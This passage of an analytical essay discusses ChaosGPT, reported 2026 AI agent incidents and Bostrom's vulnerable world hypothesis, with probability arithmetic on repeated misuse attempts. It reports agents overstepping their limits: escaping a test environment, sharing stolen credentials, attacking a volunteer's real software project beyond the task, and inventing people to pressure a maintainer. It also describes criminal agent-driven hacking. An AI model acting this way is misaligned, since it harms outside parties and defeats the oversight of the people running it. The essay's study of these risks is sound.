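Members of OpenAI's community forum who defended ChaosGPT as an obvious joke had a point, because the software could write that it would rule the world but had no special means of doing so.

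Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, made a similar point after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. He stressed that the model only supplies text for other software to act on, and he considers it nonsensical to attribute malicious intent to it.

Newport is right about how agents work, but the text they produce can still do harm. A forged payment order is also only text, and a bank that acts on it will still move the money. ChaosGPT's output went to a search engine, some files and Twitter, while in July 2026 the output of OpenAI's models went to tools that could run commands on another company's servers. One reader replied to Newport that a capable system with a narrow goal can do great damage without malice, which seems to me the better account of the July incident.

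Even if ChaosGPT's operator was joking, the model received only the text of the goals, not the intent behind them. A sincere person might have typed the same five goals and switched on the same continuous mode. If the agent had been able to act on the goals, nothing in its prompt would have indicated a joke, so a joke of this kind is safe only while the agent is incompetent or the model refuses.

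Of the three readings, this one still fits ChaosGPT best. It explains the villain's speeches, the public account and the videos without assuming a hidden plan. But it can't be used to predict what would happen if somebody repeated the joke with a much stronger agent.

### The human choices

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, on the hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She compares what the agents did to an old problem in machine learning, in which a system finds a shortcut that meets its literal goal but defeats the purpose. Saying that an AI "went rogue" can hide the decisions people made beforehand about its tools, access and instructions. She thinks the nearer danger is people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause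 harm.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the same article that people have to answer for what agents do because people create them and give them tasks. He notes that the incidents of that summer began in different ways but all involved a lack of monitoring. OpenAI's agents found a path out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta had models connected to the internet by accident, and the institute had switched access on. Newport also blames people, citing Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic and had received warnings that this could lead to a hacking incident.

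This reading fits most of the hostile episodes well. Somebody wrote the wiping prompt for Amazon Q, and somebody probably picked hackerbot-claw's targets. The agents of July 2026 are harder to explain this way. The UK institute had asked Mythos 5 to attack a practice network, but it targeted a volunteer's real software project, which went beyond what it had been asked to do.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He said AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this "and they still can't do it". Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that the models the institute tested had been through training meant to make them behave. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should almost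 never lie, yet the agent invented people to put pressure on a maintainer. Transformer also reports that the agent carried on at one point after noting that it was on the real GitHub.

Both sides can be right because they describe different risks. Hobbhahn describes operators who want something harmless and get an attack, while Mitchell describes operators who want an attack and need only an agent that obeys. An agent that goes beyond its instructions may even be a poor tool for a careful criminal, since it can attract attention, as the odd network traffic did at the institute.

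### Why stunts are a poor guide to threats

Even if the warning is right that somebody will always try to unleash a destructive AI agent, it is a mistake to treat people like ChaosGPT's operator as examples, because of how their attempts became public.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people type a goal such as "destroy humanity" into an agent, and ten of them mean it. The jokers publish one run in ten because they want an audience, while the sincere people publish one in a hundred because they want to avoid the police. The public then sees about 999 jokes and, on average, 0.1 sincere attempts. One in 1,000 of these people meant it, but only about one in 10,000 of the published cases is sincere. Counting videos therefore overstates the ratio of jokers to sincere people, and is almost no help in estimating how many sincere people there are.

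Publicity doesn't prove that somebody is joking, however. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 appeal in the Earth First! Journal, a radical environmentalist publication, for research on a virus that would kill only humans. They also quote the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself at the press of a button if it meant millions of people would die. These people announced a wish, but ChaosGPT's operator published the plan, the settings and each step as the agent took it, which makes little sense for anyone hoping to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, gave the passengers in Tokyo no warning before its attack.

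The misuse that companies and investigators uncover looks quite different from the stunts. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker gave the models tasks and left them to work out the steps, and the breach exposed some 400 million tax, vehicle, patient and other records. A Chinese-speaking group used a lead agent to split hacking jobs among sub-agents, targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment within a month. Anthropic banned the accounts.

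These operators did far more than ChaosGPT's operator, and they seem to have wanted data and access rather than the destruction of humanity. This is some evidence that skilled, hostile operators mostly have ordinary criminal or political aims, but it is limited because Anthropic can see only the people who use its own models. Someone running an open-weight model at home would not appear in its reports.

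Goal text can also make dangerous work look harmless. Lee reports that researchers used Claude for experiments meant to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and to adapt bird flu to mammals, and that some hid the purpose of their work. Most people who ask such questions probably want to understand or prevent disease. Unlike ChaosGPT's goals, their questions need not sound hostile.

### Many attempts, each with a small chance

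Somebody will always try to unleash a destructive agent, and the risk this creates depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured s for any catastrophe.

| Number of attempts | s = 1 in 100,000 | s = 1 in 10,000 | s = 1 in 1,000 |
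|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If each of 1,000 attempts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success instead of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1% to 63%, even if no more people want to do harm. Better agents could produce that increase in each attempt's chance. Nearly all of the attempts would still look hopeless to anyone who watched them.

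Reducing the number of people who try helps when the risk is small, since halving the attempts roughly halves the risk. It helps little in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where cutting the attempts from 10,000 to 5,000 leaves the risk above 99%.

### What five failures can rule out

Even if every known attempt has failed, a small number of failures does not rule out a high success rate. Suppose, again as an illustration, that five people have seriously tried to cause a catastrophe with an agent and all failed. The highest success rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is the rate s at which five failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − s)⁵ = 0.05 gives s = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

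Five failures therefore rule out very little. Bringing the upper limit on the success rate below 1% would take 299 failures without a success, and bringing it below one in 1,000 would take 2,995. According to the table, even a success rate of one in 1,000 would be dangerous if 1,000 people tried.

We have reasons to think the next ChaosGPT's chance of destroying humanity is tiny, not 45%. For example, nuclear weapons are guarded, and biological weapons demand practical skill. These reasons justify the confidence, and the short list of failed stunts adds almost nothing to it. If one of these reasons stopped holding, the list would provide little reassurance.

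### Where the calculations break down

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true of people using the same software. A thousand copies of ChaosGPT in April 2023 would have searched for much the same things and got stuck in much the same places. An average success rate of one in 1,000 could mean that each attempt independently has that chance, in which case the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 63%. It could also mean that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that every attempt succeeds, and that otherwise none do. The overall risk is then 0.1%, the same as for a single attempt.

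If one attacker publishes a method that works, many others can copy it, which raises all their chances of success at once. OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale when they shared stolen credentials on a message board.

The success rate also changes over time. Models improve, so failures with a 2023 model are poor evidence about a 2026 one. Defenders learn from attempts that nearly work, replace stolen passwords and fix the flaws attackers used. They also have AI. Lee reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security professionals in August 2026, and that the model found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Chrome, which Google then fixed. Newport expects an arms race in which attackers and owners use the same tools to find weaknesses.

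The balance between attack and defence probably differs from one kind of harm to another. A software company can often release a fix within days. People cannot update their immune systems that way, so a defence that works against a computer worm may have no equivalent against a disease.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* takes the argument about numbers to its extreme. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

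Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. A student could make one by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the secret for long or remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Some people would blow up cities out of hatred, for revenge, as part of an extortion plot, because of delusions, or "just to see what would happen". That last motive is close to the most innocent explanation of why ChaosGPT's operator ran it.

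Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

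The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people could build a nuclear device in a year, most cities might survive, but if they could just as easily make a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years.

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help much. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk from such a technology by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require. It might take one, or hundreds in different cities. If the required number is equally likely to fall in any of D orders of magnitude, halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the chance of disaster by log₁₀(2)/D, or about 0.3/D. That is ten percentage points when D is three and five when D is six, which matches his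 estimate.

No agent today is a black ball in this sense. Agents make some harmful work easier, mainly on computers, but an average person cannot use one to destroy a city. The hypothesis is relevant to ChaosGPT in a narrower way, because it explains why a person with no serious motive could still be dangerous if the technology were powerful enough and easy enough to use.

### Replies to Bostrom

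In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that people's experiences bring them into the apocalyptic residual, so its membership is not fixed and policy can shrink it. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's.

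To stop every member of the residual, Bostrom considers a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, the system would take less than 1% of world output. He says he leaves out most of the arguments against it. Ćirković worries that surveillance and policing on this scale could radicalise more people.

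His point about the changing list is good, but a novel is thin evidence for the size of the effect. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens the point. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only five to ten points, doubling it through oppression raises the risk by about the same amount. The stronger objection to total surveillance is the effect it would have on everyone else.

Ćirković also suggests that researchers could map how technologies depend on one another and find the dangerous branches in advance, as a mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. But mechanics know this because they have seen thousands of cars break down, and nobody has seen a civilisation invent a technology that destroyed it.

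Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks the real disagreement is over whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, cheap steps that could end humanity. He contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which it is extremely unlikely that any capability will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much stronger government. People who assume a friendly world can see ChaosGPT as a harmless joke and expect later versions to be harmless too, while those who take the vulnerable world seriously have reason to worry about later versions even if they agree that the operator was joking.

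Nielsen also explains why a long history without disaster is less reassuring than it appears. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust, each grain in a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire and would think one impossible. Someone who understood the chemistry could deliberately set the surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark, a combination that might not occur by chance in billions of years.
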